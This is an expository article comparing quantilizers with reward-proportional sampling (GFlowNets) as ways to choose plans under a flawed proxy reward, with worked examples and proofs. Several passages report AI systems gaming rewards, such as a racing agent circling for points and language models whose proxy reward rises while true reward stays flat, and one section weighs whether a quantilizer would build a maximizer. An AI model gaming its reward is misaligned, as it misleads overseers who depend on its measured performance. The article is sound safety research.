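# Reward-Proportional Sampling Compared with Quantilization

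## Two ways to choose a plan without maximizing reward

Quantilization and reward-proportional sampling are two ways for an AI system to choose a plan, meaning a complete course of action to output or carry out, when the score it relies on is imperfect. The usual rule, maximization, takes the plan with the highest score. Quantilization and proportional sampling both choose at random, with odds that favour high scores. A quantilizer starts from a probability distribution that people have reason to trust, such as the actions a careful human might take, and draws from the best-scoring fraction of it. A reward-proportional sampler needs only the scores, and it chooses a plan with twice the score twice as often. Quantilization came from AI safety research, and the best-known recent work on proportional sampling began with the search for new drug molecules.

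The score is a proxy reward, a number that the system computes for a plan and that may differ from what its designers want. Designers use proxies because they can seldom write down everything they care about. MIRI's *New paper*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announcing the first paper on quantilizers, gives the example of a system that is tasked with making money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A plan's cost is the harm it does that the proxy reward leaves out, and is assumed to be zero or more. A plan is catastrophic if its cost is so large that only the plan's probability matters.

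### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control events. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) applies this observation to AI, where a proxy tends to stop matching the goal once a system searches for a high score. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners for points. It kept driving in a small circle, hitting the same boost, and never finished the race.

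Recent language models also show a gap between proxy and true reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked both while a legal reasoning model trained. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found a similar gap without any training on the task. In its simple grid worlds, frontier models earned high observed reward but did poorly on hidden safety objectives.

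Maximizing a flawed proxy is not always dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that if the proxy reward and the true value of every available plan differ by at most ε, the maximizer loses at most 2ε in true value compared with the best plan, because the proxy overrates the chosen plan by at most ε and underrates the best one by at most ε. This bound requires the error to be small on every available plan, but designers check a proxy on plans they have seen, and an error that is small on those may be enormous on a plan that only a hard search finds.

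Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, proved that in a finite world where humans rate no state as perfect, there is always a proxy that is wrong about only one state but still drives human value to its minimum as optimizing power grows. In their example, two trains approach a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. Humans give 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to one train turning, depending on which, and 0 to both turning, because then they crash. A proxy that copies the first three values but gives the crash 1.0 is wrong about only one of the four states, yet an agent that maximizes it crashes the trains. The theorem shows that such proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one.

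A proxy that tracks quality well in ordinary use can still be unsafe to maximize. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a text generator has three possible outputs. Two are common, at 49% each, with true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of only 0.4, but it has a superficial feature that the reward model scores highly. The rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, respectively. Across the generator's normal output, reward and acceptability have a correlation of about 0.88, which most people would take as a sign of a good proxy. A maximizer nevertheless produces the third output every time, because it has the highest reward despite being the least acceptable.

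Demski and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart, in which strong optimization leaves the range where the proxy correlated with the goal. They distinguish it from milder disappointments, such as picking basketball players by height and finding that they play less well than the trend suggested. The extreme case worries them because it comes without warning. Weak optimization may never reach the region where the proxy fails, so a system can look well behaved until its search becomes strong enough to get there.

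### Mild optimization

If searching hard finds the bad plans, an obvious remedy is to search less hard. Mild optimization means choosing plans that score well without pushing the score as high as possible. *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a very capable system asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, rather than using the world's resources to raise its score by a tiny amount.

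Some theory suggests that restraint can be beneficial. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy causes a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. The paper's example is a coding agent in charge of an energy grid's software. Serious harm would take competence, since an agent that acted at random would struggle to get even one change accepted, let alone bring down the grid. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both averts the catastrophe and gives valuable results. This is an argument for restraint in general, not for a particular form of it.

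Satisficing, which accepts any plan above a threshold, allows mild plans but does not exclude extreme ones, even when the threshold is modest. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% probability of success. The first strategy the system considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, and that strategy may well pass. Arbital adds that building a separate maximizer could also count as an acceptable plan.

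Satisficing does not specify which acceptable plan the system will take, whereas quantilization and proportional sampling each assign a definite probability to every plan.

### The two rules

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer uses a proxy reward, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and a reference distribution γ (gamma). A reference distribution is a probability distribution over plans that a choice rule starts from. It counts as trusted if people know its expected cost is low. As one candidate, MIRI suggests a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them.

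To run the rule, sort the plans by proxy reward and work down from the top, adding up the probability that γ gives to each, until the total reaches q. Discard everything below that point and scale up the rest so that it sums to 1. Carey gives the exact definition, which in the present notation reads:

- Q(x) = γ(x)/q, if plan x lies above the cut-off
- Q(x) = 1 − Σ γ(y)/q, summing over all plans y above the cut-off, if x is the plan at the cut-off
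- Q(x) = 0, if x lies below it

The middle line covers a plan that straddles the boundary, which receives whatever probability is left over. "The top 1%" means 1% of the probability in γ, not 1% of the plans, so it may cover a handful of plans or a great many. With q = 1 the quantilizer imitates γ, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches the maximizer, restricted to plans that have some probability under γ. For q between 0 and 1, it never makes a plan more than 1/q times as likely as γ does, and Taylor's theorems about cost depend on this limit.

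The proportional sampler has a shorter definition:

π(x) = R(x)/Z, where Z = Σ R(x′)

Reward-proportional sampling chooses plan x with probability R(x)/Z, where R(x) is the plan's proxy reward, which must not be negative, and Z is the total reward of all the plans. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, trained a neural network called a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, to build objects step by step and output each with probability proportional to its reward. They wanted varied batches of candidate molecules for laboratory tests, and standard reward maximization tended to settle on one or a very few. They acknowledged that R was a cheap proxy for the laboratory result and planned to retrain it whenever new results came in. A molecule that the proxy overrates wastes a test, but the result helps improve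 the next proxy. Someone who carries out a plan in the world may not get a chance to correct the proxy and try again.

The formula isn't specific to molecules. In a tutorial, Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) describe the objects a GFlowNet constructs as things like thoughts, plans or explanations. The reward exponent, the power to which every reward is raised before sampling, controls how selective the sampler is. A higher exponent shifts probability towards the highest-reward objects, and a very high one comes close to maximization.

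A quantilizer uses the reward only to rank plans, so a plan that scores a hundred times higher than the runner-up gains nothing from the margin. A proportional sampler, defined by π(x) = R(x)/Z, chooses that plan a hundred times as often as the runner-up. The quantilizer also needs a base distribution γ, which the proportional sampler does not use.

### Measuring the distance from a reference distribution

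Comparing the two rules requires a measure of how far each one moves from a reference distribution γ. The simplest is the density ratio, which is the probability the rule gives a plan divided by the probability γ gives it. If γ gives a plan a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the rule gives it 1 in 100, the density ratio is 0.01/0.0001 = 100.

The KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler, is the average logarithm of the density ratio, where the average uses the rule's own probabilities:

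KL = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/γ(x))

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats. For the same plan, suppose the rule scales down the probabilities of all other plans by the same factor, so that their combined probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.99. Then KL = 0.01 × ln(100) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999), which is about 0.046 − 0.010, or 0.036 nats. The divergence is tiny even though the rule has made one plan a hundred times more likely, because the average gives that plan a weight of only 1%.

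Developers can keep a system near a reference distribution by limiting either its KL divergence from that distribution or the largest density ratio between the two. A penalty or cap on the KL divergence is called a KL anchor. The Alignment Forum post *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* places the KL divergence and the logarithm of the largest density ratio in one family of measures. A system that trades its score off against the largest ratio becomes a quantilizer, while trading it off against the KL divergence gives a rule that multiplies the reference probabilities by an exponential function of the score. The plain proportional sampler doesn't trade its score off against either measure.

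### An example with 10,000 plans

In this invented example, there are 10,000 plans. Most are idle and achieve almost nothing, some are ordinary, and a few are excellent. Ten are catastrophic, and they have by far the highest proxy reward because the proxy doesn't measure the harm they do. A trusted distribution γ, perhaps an estimate of what a careful human operator would do, gives those ten plans a combined probability of 1 in 10,000.

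| Group | Number of plans | Proxy reward of each | Total probability under γ | Maximizer | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Proportional sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 9,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 27.7% |
| Ordinary | 900 | 1 | 0.45 | 0% | 0% | 27.7% |
| Excellent | 90 | 5 | 0.0499 | 0% | 99% | 13.8% |
| Catastrophic | 10 | 100 | 0.0001 | 100% | 1% | 30.8% |

The maximizer is certain to pick a catastrophic plan. The quantilizer samples from the top 1% of γ, which consists of all ten catastrophic plans, with a combined probability of 0.0001 under γ, and excellent plans with the remaining 0.0099. Dividing by q gives a 0.0001/0.01 = 1% chance of catastrophe, which is a hundred times the risk of following γ itself and which few people would call safe. But the other 99% of draws are excellent plans, which γ alone would yield only about one time in twenty.

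The proportional sampler doesn't use γ. The four groups have total rewards of 900, 900, 450 and 1,000, so Z = 3,250. The ten catastrophic plans account for 1,000 of this total, so the sampler picks one of them in 1,000/3,250 of draws, or about 31%.

This example doesn't show which rule is safer in general, because it uses a γ that gives catastrophic plans almost no probability and a proxy that is badly wrong exactly where the reward is largest. A worse γ or a better proxy could reverse the result. A stronger basis for comparison would be a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of a catastrophic plan, one that holds even when nobody knows which plans the proxy has misjudged. The open questions are which of the two rules has such a limit, what assumptions it depends on, and, in particular, whether any limit still holds for a proportional sampler with no trusted reference distribution and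 no KL anchor.

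## The case for quantilizers: a bound inherited from a trusted distribution

In 2015 and 2016 Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proved a limit on the harm a quantilizer can do. The limit holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful, because it comes entirely from the reference distribution γ. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the idea with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Someone who picks at random will very likely get a good apple without inspecting any. Picking at random from the best-looking tenth is riskier, since the rotten apple may be in it, but at most ten times riskier.

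### The cost bound

The bound starts from the limit of 1/q on a quantilizer's density ratio, which takes only a few steps to prove. Plans above the cut-off have exactly 1/q times their probability under γ, and plans below it have none, so only the plan at the cut-off, x, needs checking. The cut-off is where the running total of probability reaches q, so x and the plans above it have a combined probability of at least q under γ:

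γ(x) + Σ γ(y) ≥ q, summing over all plans y above the cut-off

Dividing by q and rearranging gives 1 − Σ γ(y)/q ≤ γ(x)/q. The left side is the leftover probability that the quantilizer gives to x, so Q(x) ≤ γ(x)/q for every plan.

The bound on cost follows in one line. If c(x) is the cost of plan x, then

Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ Σ (γ(x)/q)c(x) = (1/q) × Σ γ(x)c(x)

The inequality holds term by term because no cost is negative. The expected cost of using the quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost of following γ. As MIRI puts the result in numbers, drawing from the top 10% multiplies the expected cost by at most 10, and drawing from the top 1% by at most 100. To get a bound on catastrophe, let c(x) be 1 for catastrophic plans and 0 for all others. Expected cost is then the probability of a catastrophe, and

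P(catastrophe) ≤ γ(catastrophe)/q

The proof assumes nothing about c except that it is never negative. Designers only need to know that γ rarely produces catastrophic plans. They don't need to list the ways a plan could go wrong, or even be able to recognize a catastrophic one. In the example with 10,000 plans, the quantilizer's 1% chance of catastrophe equals the bound, so no other set of catastrophic plans with the same total probability under γ could make it higher.

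The bound is γ's own risk divided by q, so it is useful only if that risk is far below q. If γ produces a catastrophe one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most one time in 10,000. If γ does so one time in 50, the bound on the probability is 2, which rules out nothing. The bound also covers only a single choice of plan, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

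A designer who will accept a probability r of catastrophe needs a q of at least γ(catastrophe)/r. Demski and Garrabrant ask how anyone is supposed to estimate γ's expected error or choose r. They also think control over r is dangerous, because raising it will seem to improve performance until a failure that may be sudden. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied a related quantilizing agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* and took its threshold as given. They left open when an agent could adjust the threshold itself as it gained experience.

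### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is the best rule among those whose expected cost is at most 1/q times γ's for every possible cost function. Suppose a rule P gives some plan z a probability greater than γ(z)/q. If z has a cost of 1/γ(z) and every other plan has a cost of zero, the expected cost under γ is γ(z) × 1/γ(z) = 1. Under P it is P(z)/γ(z), which is more than 1/q, so P violates the bound.

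A rule can therefore meet the designers' demand only if no plan has a density ratio above 1/q. Only the largest ratio matters, so a rule that makes one plan far too likely fails to meet the demand even if it treats the other 9,999 cautiously. A rule that gives any probability to a plan that is impossible under γ has no guarantee, because the adversary can raise that plan's cost without limit and leave γ's expected cost unchanged.

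Among the rules that satisfy the limit, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward. The limit caps each plan's probability at γ(x)/q, and the probabilities must sum to 1. The quantilizer gives the highest-scoring plan its maximum probability, then the next highest, and so on until the total reaches 1. Any other allocation gives some probability to one plan while a higher-scoring plan is still below its cap, so moving probability to the higher-scoring plan would increase the expected reward.

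This theorem is about guarantees, and a rule with a poor guarantee can still turn out well. In the running example, a rule that always chose one particular excellent plan would never cause a catastrophe, whereas the quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so 1% of the time. But if the 90 excellent plans are equally likely under γ, each has a probability of about 1 in 1,800, so always choosing one of them gives a density ratio of about 1,800, compared with 100 for the quantilizer. The rule does well only because the chosen plan happens to be harmless, which designers who know nothing about the cost function can't tell. Designers who do know something about it may be able to beat a quantilizer, since Taylor's adversary can use cost functions that they could rule out.

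### Maximizing true value in the worst case

Taylor later reached the same rule by looking for an answer to Goodhart's law. Let R(x) be the proxy reward of a plan and V(x) its true value. Designers don't know V, but they know that the absolute difference between R and V averages at most k under γ. They want the rule with the highest expected true value in the worst case.

An adversary choosing V would never set it above R, because that would use up some of the permitted error to help the designers. So the adversary is really choosing a cost, R(x) − V(x), that is never negative and averages at most k under γ. The most damaging choice is to load all of it onto the plan with the largest density ratio. If that ratio is t, the expected loss is kt. For a given t, the quantilizer with q = 1/t earns the most proxy reward, so the best rule is a quantilizer for some value of q, and its expected true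 value is at least

(expected proxy reward) − k/q

If this is negative for every q, and doing nothing is worth zero, the system should do nothing.

The running example shows how to choose q. For simplicity, suppose each catastrophic plan has a proxy reward of 100 but a true value of −100, and the proxy is accurate for every other plan. The average error under γ is then k = 0.0001 × 200 = 0.02.

| q | Expected proxy reward | Guaranteed true value |
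|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates γ) | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 5.19 | 4.79 |
| 0.01 | 5.95 | 3.95 |
| 0.001 | 14.5 | −5.5 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | −100 |

The best choice is q = 0.05, where the top slice contains all of the excellent plans and none of the ordinary ones, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.2%. As q shrinks further, the proxy reward keeps rising while the guaranteed value falls, so someone who watched only the proxy would miss the decline. A designer who knew that k was zero could make q as small as they liked. If all plans had the same proxy reward, departing from γ would gain nothing.

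Jeremy Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, applied the same worst-case reasoning to toy problems. Gillen computed the distribution over policies that does best in the worst case across all value functions satisfying a given error bound. The resulting distribution optimizes harder when the information about the proxy is better.

### When the proxy can also underrate plans

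Taylor's cost bound assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out is harmful. Carey relaxes this assumption in a robust reward problem, where a plan's performance is the sum of a known explicit reward U and an unknown implicit reward I. The system also has a distribution of human demonstrations, which serves as γ. The demonstrations are "k-adequate" if their average implicit reward is at least −k. The idea is that good teachers will demonstrate anything they leave out of their instructions. Without a condition like this, no strategy could guarantee anything. The task is to find the strategy with the best worst-case performance, and the answer depends on how positive or negative the implicit reward can be.

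**Hidden costs only.** If the implicit reward is never positive, the problem is Taylor's, and a quantilizer has the best guarantee. Carey extends the result to plans with a hidden benefit of up to b. The quantity b − I(x) is never negative and averages at most b + k under γ, so the cost bound applies to it, and under the quantilizer it averages at most (b + k)/q. The expected implicit reward is therefore at least

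b − (b + k)/q = −k/q − b(1 − q)/q

A quantilizer still has the best guarantee available, but hidden benefits make that guarantee much weaker. With k = 0.02 and q = 0.01, the expected hidden loss is at most 2 if there are no hidden benefits. If hidden benefits can be as large as b = 10, the limit rises to 992. The average can look harmless because large benefits from some plans offset large harms from others, and a quantilizer may keep the harmful plans and discard the beneficial ones.

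**Limited losses.** Suppose a plan can be better than it looks by any amount, but worse by at most L. Maximizing guarantees at least the highest explicit reward minus L, and imitating the demonstrations guarantees at least their average explicit reward minus k. No strategy, including a quantilizer between these two extremes, can guarantee more than the better of the two. In the running example, maximization has the better guarantee if L is below about 99, and imitation has it otherwise.

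**Unlimited error in both directions.** Here only exact imitation has any guarantee. A strategy S that differs from γ must make some plan a more likely than γ does and some plan b less likely. An adversary can give a an implicit reward of −m/γ(a) and b an implicit reward of +m/γ(b). Under γ these cancel exactly, so the demonstrations look fine. Under S the harm comes up too often and the benefit too seldom, for an expected loss of

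m × (S(a)/γ(a) − S(b)/γ(b))

The bracketed term is positive and m can be arbitrarily large, so the loss is unbounded. This is as true of a quantilizer with q = 0.99 as of a maximizer.

Carey concludes that quantilization has a useful theoretical guarantee only if the implicit reward has an upper limit, though in experiments it also helped on tasks without one. An upper limit is hard to defend for a very capable system with an open-ended task, since its actions could do enormous good as well as enormous harm. Narrower tasks may come closer to the case where the only hidden effects are costs. The people giving the demonstrations would have to reflect everything important in either the reward or their own behaviour, the system would have to avoid making large unseen benefits rarer, and doing somewhat better than a human would have to be enough. Some jobs meet these conditions, but much of what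 people want advanced AI to do does not.

### Adding a bonus for likely plans

Designers might hope to get the same protection more simply, by giving the system a bonus for plans that γ makes likely and then letting it maximize. Each plan would have the score

R(x) + λ ln γ(x)

where λ sets the weight of the bonus. A random choice among plans can't have a higher expected score than the best plan in the mix, so the maximum always lies at a single plan, barring ties. The density ratio for that plan is 1/γ(x), whatever λ is.

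In the running example, with the probability in each group divided evenly, the bonus makes the system choose an excellent plan instead of a catastrophic one once λ is above about 24. But it chooses the same excellent plan every time, with the density ratio of 1,800 worked out above. Longer plans raise this ratio. Even an ordinary page of text is extremely improbable under a model of human writing, because a person could have written so many other pages. Carey considers the limiting case of a continuum of possible plans, where each plan has probability zero under γ and a system that settles on one can suffer an unlimited loss.

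A KL penalty looks similar, but it has an additional term that depends on the system's own probabilities and penalizes putting all the probability in one place. The best rule under this penalty is therefore random. It is the exponential reweighting of γ described earlier, known as a reward-tilted distribution, and its density ratios depend on how large the reward can get.

### Would a quantilizer build a maximizer?

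The worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer could apply to quantilizers too. MIRI replies that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but not to quantilize. If handing the task to a maximizer is very unlikely under γ, a quantilizer will seldom do it, even if the maximizer would score very highly. This follows from the cost bound when building a maximizer is treated as the catastrophe.

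Demski and Garrabrant are less reassured, pointing out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the quantilization algorithm when it improves itself or builds new agents. This is compatible with the bound, which gives the quantilizer no reason to make its successors mild. The bound does limit how often a quantilizer builds a dangerous successor, but only in proportion to how often this happens under γ. The risk therefore depends heavily on whose behaviour γ describes. A distribution modelled on machine-learning engineers would give "train a system to maximize this score" a sizeable probability, because they do this routinely.

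### Cutting off the top

If the worst plans are at the very top of the ranking, it seems odd to leave them in. Alex Altair (2023) asked about this in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* A system could, for example, sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or always take the plan at the 99th percentile.

Under Taylor's assumptions, trimming makes the guarantee slightly worse. The band from the 90th to the 99th percentile holds 9% of γ's probability, so the largest density ratio is 1/0.09, or about 11, compared with 10 for the whole top tenth. The expected proxy reward also falls. The adversary can put the cost on any plan, so it chooses one inside the band. Always taking the plan at the 99th percentile is far worse by this standard because, like the log-probability bonus, it puts all the probability on one plan.

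Assuming an adversary may be too pessimistic here, though. In the running example, removing the top 0.01% of γ from a quantilizer with q = 0.05 would eliminate every catastrophic plan and raise the largest density ratio only from 20 to 20.04. That small increase is worth accepting for anyone who believes that the proxy's worst errors are at the top. One reply to Altair gives conditions that would justify the cut. If the gap between proxy and true value grows quickly enough, the rule with the best worst case can itself leave out the top of the distribution. And if designers know how both the true value and the proxy's error are distributed, they can calculate the best percentile and always choose it instead of sampling. According to the same reply, however, the answer is sometimes quite sensitive to small mistakes about those distributions.

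*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how the effect of selecting harder by a proxy depends on the distribution of the proxy's error. Here the proxy equals the goal plus an error, and selecting harder means keeping a smaller top fraction. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, selecting harder stays useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, selecting harder first becomes useless and then lowers the expected value of the goal. Discarding the highest-scoring plans makes sense in that last case, but it throws away the best plans when selecting harder is still useful.

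Another reply to Altair objects that trimming suits only modest tasks. It would be fine for an AI that stacks blocks, where 99th-percentile human performance is enough. But someone who wants a cure for cancer needs a plan that people would almost never come up with, and a rule that confines the system to likely plans excludes that plan too. *Would it help to cut off the top few percent*, an answer on the website AISafety.info, argues that the cut would probably make the system safer, given a sensible utility function and a good safe distribution, but that proving this would take many extra assumptions. Designers who have good reason to think the errors lie at the top should probably make the cut, but their safety case then depends on that belief as well as on γ.

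### Butterfly effects

An ordinary action can have large consequences through chains of events that nobody could trace. Leaving home a minute later, for example, may change who wins an election. Taylor worried that most ordinary actions might be either very good or very bad for this reason, and that a superintelligent system could predict which. The expected cost of following γ would then be very high, but people would not notice it because an equally high expected benefit cancels it.

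Suppose half the plans under γ eventually lead to a gain of 1,000 and half to a loss of 1,000. The gains and losses average to zero, but the cost bound counts only losses, so γ's expected cost is 500 and the bound for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is 50,000. No plan can lose more than 1,000, so this bound rules nothing out. If the plans with the highest proxy reward happened to be harmful, the quantilizer could draw all its plans from the harmful half.

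How likely that is depends on whether the remote effects are related to the proxy reward. If they aren't, gains and losses cancel in the top 1% just as they do in γ as a whole, and the quantilizer is no worse than a person in this respect. The worry is greater for a system that can foresee these effects, because its scores may depend on them. The objection has no general answer. It amounts to Carey's case of unlimited error in both directions, where any departure from γ loses the guarantee. Restricting quantilizers to tasks with contained consequences would help, if someone can find a reliable way to contain them.

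### Choosing γ and q

All of this depends on a trustworthy γ. Adam Jermyn (2022) writes in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that designers need a distribution they could sample many times without ever getting a bad output, and that nobody knows how to write one down. The natural substitute is a generative model trained on what people do, but the model may not have learned the right distribution.

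Jermyn sees an awkward tradeoff even with a perfect γ. A system that samples from the actions of good people is very unlikely to take over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. Shrinking q raises the limit on both probabilities together. Finding a plan in the top thousandth also takes about a thousand samples and provides only about ten bits of selection, since 2 to the power of 10 is roughly 1,000. MIRI reports a proposal of Taylor's called targeted impact, which would require low impact only in a restricted domain and so might bring some of the benefits of maximization without the proportional increase in risk. Jermyn could not see where the improvement came from, because the resulting condition looked the same as the ordinary one.

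A harsher criticism, that quantilization is little more than a cap on the length of a system's output, applies only if γ gives every plan with a short description a fair probability, as a random draw over computer programs would. With such a γ, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 performs about as well as a maximizer that has to specify its plan in about ten bits, apart from a fixed overhead. A γ modelled on careful people can give some plans with short descriptions a very low probability, such as "seize the power grid", because careful people almost never do them.

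Even with a good γ, q can be chosen badly. In the running example, q = 0.5 is safe but not very useful, since 90% of the draws are ordinary plans. At q = 0.0001, every draw is catastrophic. An alternative design drops the fixed fraction and samples from all plans that score within, say, 10% of the maximum. This avoids the ordinary plans but is more likely to leave only dangerous ones. In the example, the highest score is 100, and only the catastrophic plans come within 10% of it. If every high-scoring plan is harmful, the problem is the proxy, and no choice of q will fix it.

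Designers can improve their chances by setting up the task so that a safe plan scores well. They might ask for a single paperclip, cap the reward at one, and give the system access to metal and simple machinery. People can then be fairly confident that a safe way to make the paperclip exists. If so, there are probably many similar ways, and together they may have enough probability under γ to fill most of the top slice. This method works for tasks that people already know how to do, but those are the tasks for which they least need a quantilizer.

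By the end of 2020, in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Abram Demski was beginning to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point for the more ambitious designs he had been building on them. A reply to Jermyn makes the narrower argument that quantilizers are meant to be safer than a maximizer when the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't require filtering it very hard. They were never meant to make a generative model safer than it already is. The reply treats the tradeoff between safety and selection as a fairly minor problem, and the possibility that the training distribution may not have been safe to begin with as a bigger one.

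## The case for sampling in proportion to reward

A quantilizer is only as safe as its reference distribution, and a trustworthy one is hard to find. Reward-proportional sampling avoids this problem because it uses only reward scores.

### Many candidates instead of one

The appeal of sampling in proportion to reward is clearest in drug discovery, where the score is often an estimate of an estimate. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) describes the reward that Bengio and colleagues used when they introduced the GFlowNet. A neural network trained on the docking scores of 300,000 molecules predicted each molecule's score. The docking score is itself only a computed approximation of how well a molecule binds to a target and inhibits it, so the top-scoring molecule may well fail in the laboratory. But quite different structures can bind to the same target, so a chemist who has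 several of them still has others to try if one fails.

Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021), in *GFlowNet Foundations*, say that this variety can make a search more robust to a misspecified proxy. One of their examples is choosing the order in which a computer runs a set of operations. A proxy quickly estimates a schedule's running time, but timing it on the real hardware is slow, so it helps to have a varied shortlist to test.

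The variety need not lower the average reward much. *Cell Morphology-Guided Small Molecule Generation with GFlowNets* (2024) compared a GFlowNet with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method, in a search for molecules guided by their expected effect on the appearance of cells. The two methods had similar average rewards, but the GFlowNet's top candidates were more varied.

When a system draws one plan and carries it out, the plans it didn't draw don't make it any safer, so the case for proportional sampling as a safety measure needs a further argument.

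### Building a plan step by step

There are usually far too many plans to calculate Z by adding up their rewards. A GFlowNet avoids this sum by learning how likely each step in building a plan should be.

*GFlowNet Foundations* explains the method with a flow of liquid. Liquid enters at an empty plan, runs through partly built plans, and drains out at complete ones. Write F(s→s′) for the amount that runs from partial plan s to the next stage s′, and F(s) for the total passing through s. The flow has to meet two conditions:

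- At every partial plan, the amount flowing in equals the amount flowing out.
- At every complete plan x, the amount arriving equals R(x).

No liquid appears or disappears along the way, so the amount entering at the start must be the total reward, Z. The system then chooses each step in proportion to the flow:

P(s′ given s) = F(s→s′)/F(s)

A drop of liquid that follows these probabilities ends at x with probability R(x)/Z, because R(x) of the Z units drain out there.

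Suppose an office assistant is arranging an event and has time for two tasks. It can start by booking a room or by inviting guests. If it books the room first, it can then invite guests or order food. If it invites guests first, it can then book the room or set up a video link. That makes three possible plans, with these rewards:

- room and food: 1
- room and guests: 4
- guests and video link: 3

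The total is Z = 8. The order of the tasks doesn't matter, so two routes lead to the plan with a room and guests. If half of that plan's 4 units flow along each route, the flow through "book a room" is 1 + 2 = 3, and the flow through "invite guests" is 2 + 3 = 5.

| Route | Probability of first step | Probability of second step | Probability of route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room, then food | 3/8 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
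| Room, then guests | 3/8 | 2/3 | 2/8 |
| Guests, then room | 5/8 | 2/5 | 2/8 |
| Guests, then video link | 5/8 | 3/5 | 3/8 |

The assistant ends up with a room and guests in 4/8 of cases, which is that plan's share of the reward. Splitting the plan's flow equally was an arbitrary choice. If all 4 units went through "book a room", the assistant would book the room first with probability 5/8 and then invite guests with probability 4/5, which again gives 1/2.

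### The trajectory balance loss

In a real problem nobody can fill in the flows by hand, so a neural network has to learn them. The network is commonly trained with the trajectory balance loss, which Nikolay Malkin and colleagues introduced in 2022. The loss checks one complete route at a time.

The loss uses the network's step probabilities, its current estimate of Z, and a set of backward probabilities. A backward probability says how likely each possible previous stage is, given where the route has got to. In the example, the plan with a room and guests has a backward probability of 1/2 for each of its two previous stages. For a route τ that ends at plan x, the loss is

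(ln [Z × P(τ) / (R(x) × B(τ))])²

where P(τ) is the product of the step probabilities along the route and B(τ) is the product of the backward probabilities.

For the route "room, then guests", the top of the fraction is 8 × 3/8 × 2/3 = 2, and the bottom is 4 × 1/2 = 2. The fraction equals 1, and its logarithm is zero, so there is no loss. If the network booked the room first with probability 1/2 instead of 3/8, the top would be 8 × 1/2 × 2/3, or about 2.67, and the loss would be about 0.08. Training would then lower the probability of this route.

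A network with zero loss on every route samples plans in proportion to reward. Zero loss means that P(τ) = R(x) × B(τ)/Z for every route τ that leads to plan x. The total probability of x is the sum of P(τ) over those routes. Their backward probabilities B(τ) sum to 1, since every way of taking x apart leads back to the start, so the total probability of x is R(x)/Z. The probabilities of all the plans must also sum to 1, so the learned Z must equal the total reward, even though the network never added up the rewards.

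A trained network only approximates this. In *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*, Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) point out that training with this loss is inefficient while the estimate of Z is inaccurate. Bengio and colleagues say in their tutorial that the main danger is underfitting, where the network fails to learn the reward's full shape. Overfitting is less of a worry because the system can query the reward function as often as the computing budget allows. A network can miss a whole group of high-reward plans if it never visits any of them. If it misses harmless plans, it samples the dangerous plans it has found with probability greater than R(x)/Z.

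### Proportional sampling as reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize its expected reward. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy −Σ π(x) ln π(x), which is largest when the system spreads its choices evenly. If the reward for plan x is ln R(x), the system maximizes

Σ π(x) ln R(x) − Σ π(x) ln π(x)

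This expression equals ln Z minus the KL divergence of π from the distribution R(x)/Z. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The expression is therefore largest when the system chooses each plan with probability R(x)/Z. A proportional sampler is also a maximizer, but its objective includes variety as well as score.

This works directly if the system picks a plan in one go. If it builds the plan in steps, the entropy bonus applies to routes rather than plans, so a plan with several routes is counted several times. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) illustrate this problem with molecules in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*. In the event example, the four routes would have weights of 1, 4, 4 and 3. The assistant would choose a room and guests in 8/12, or two thirds, of cases, when it should do so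 in half.

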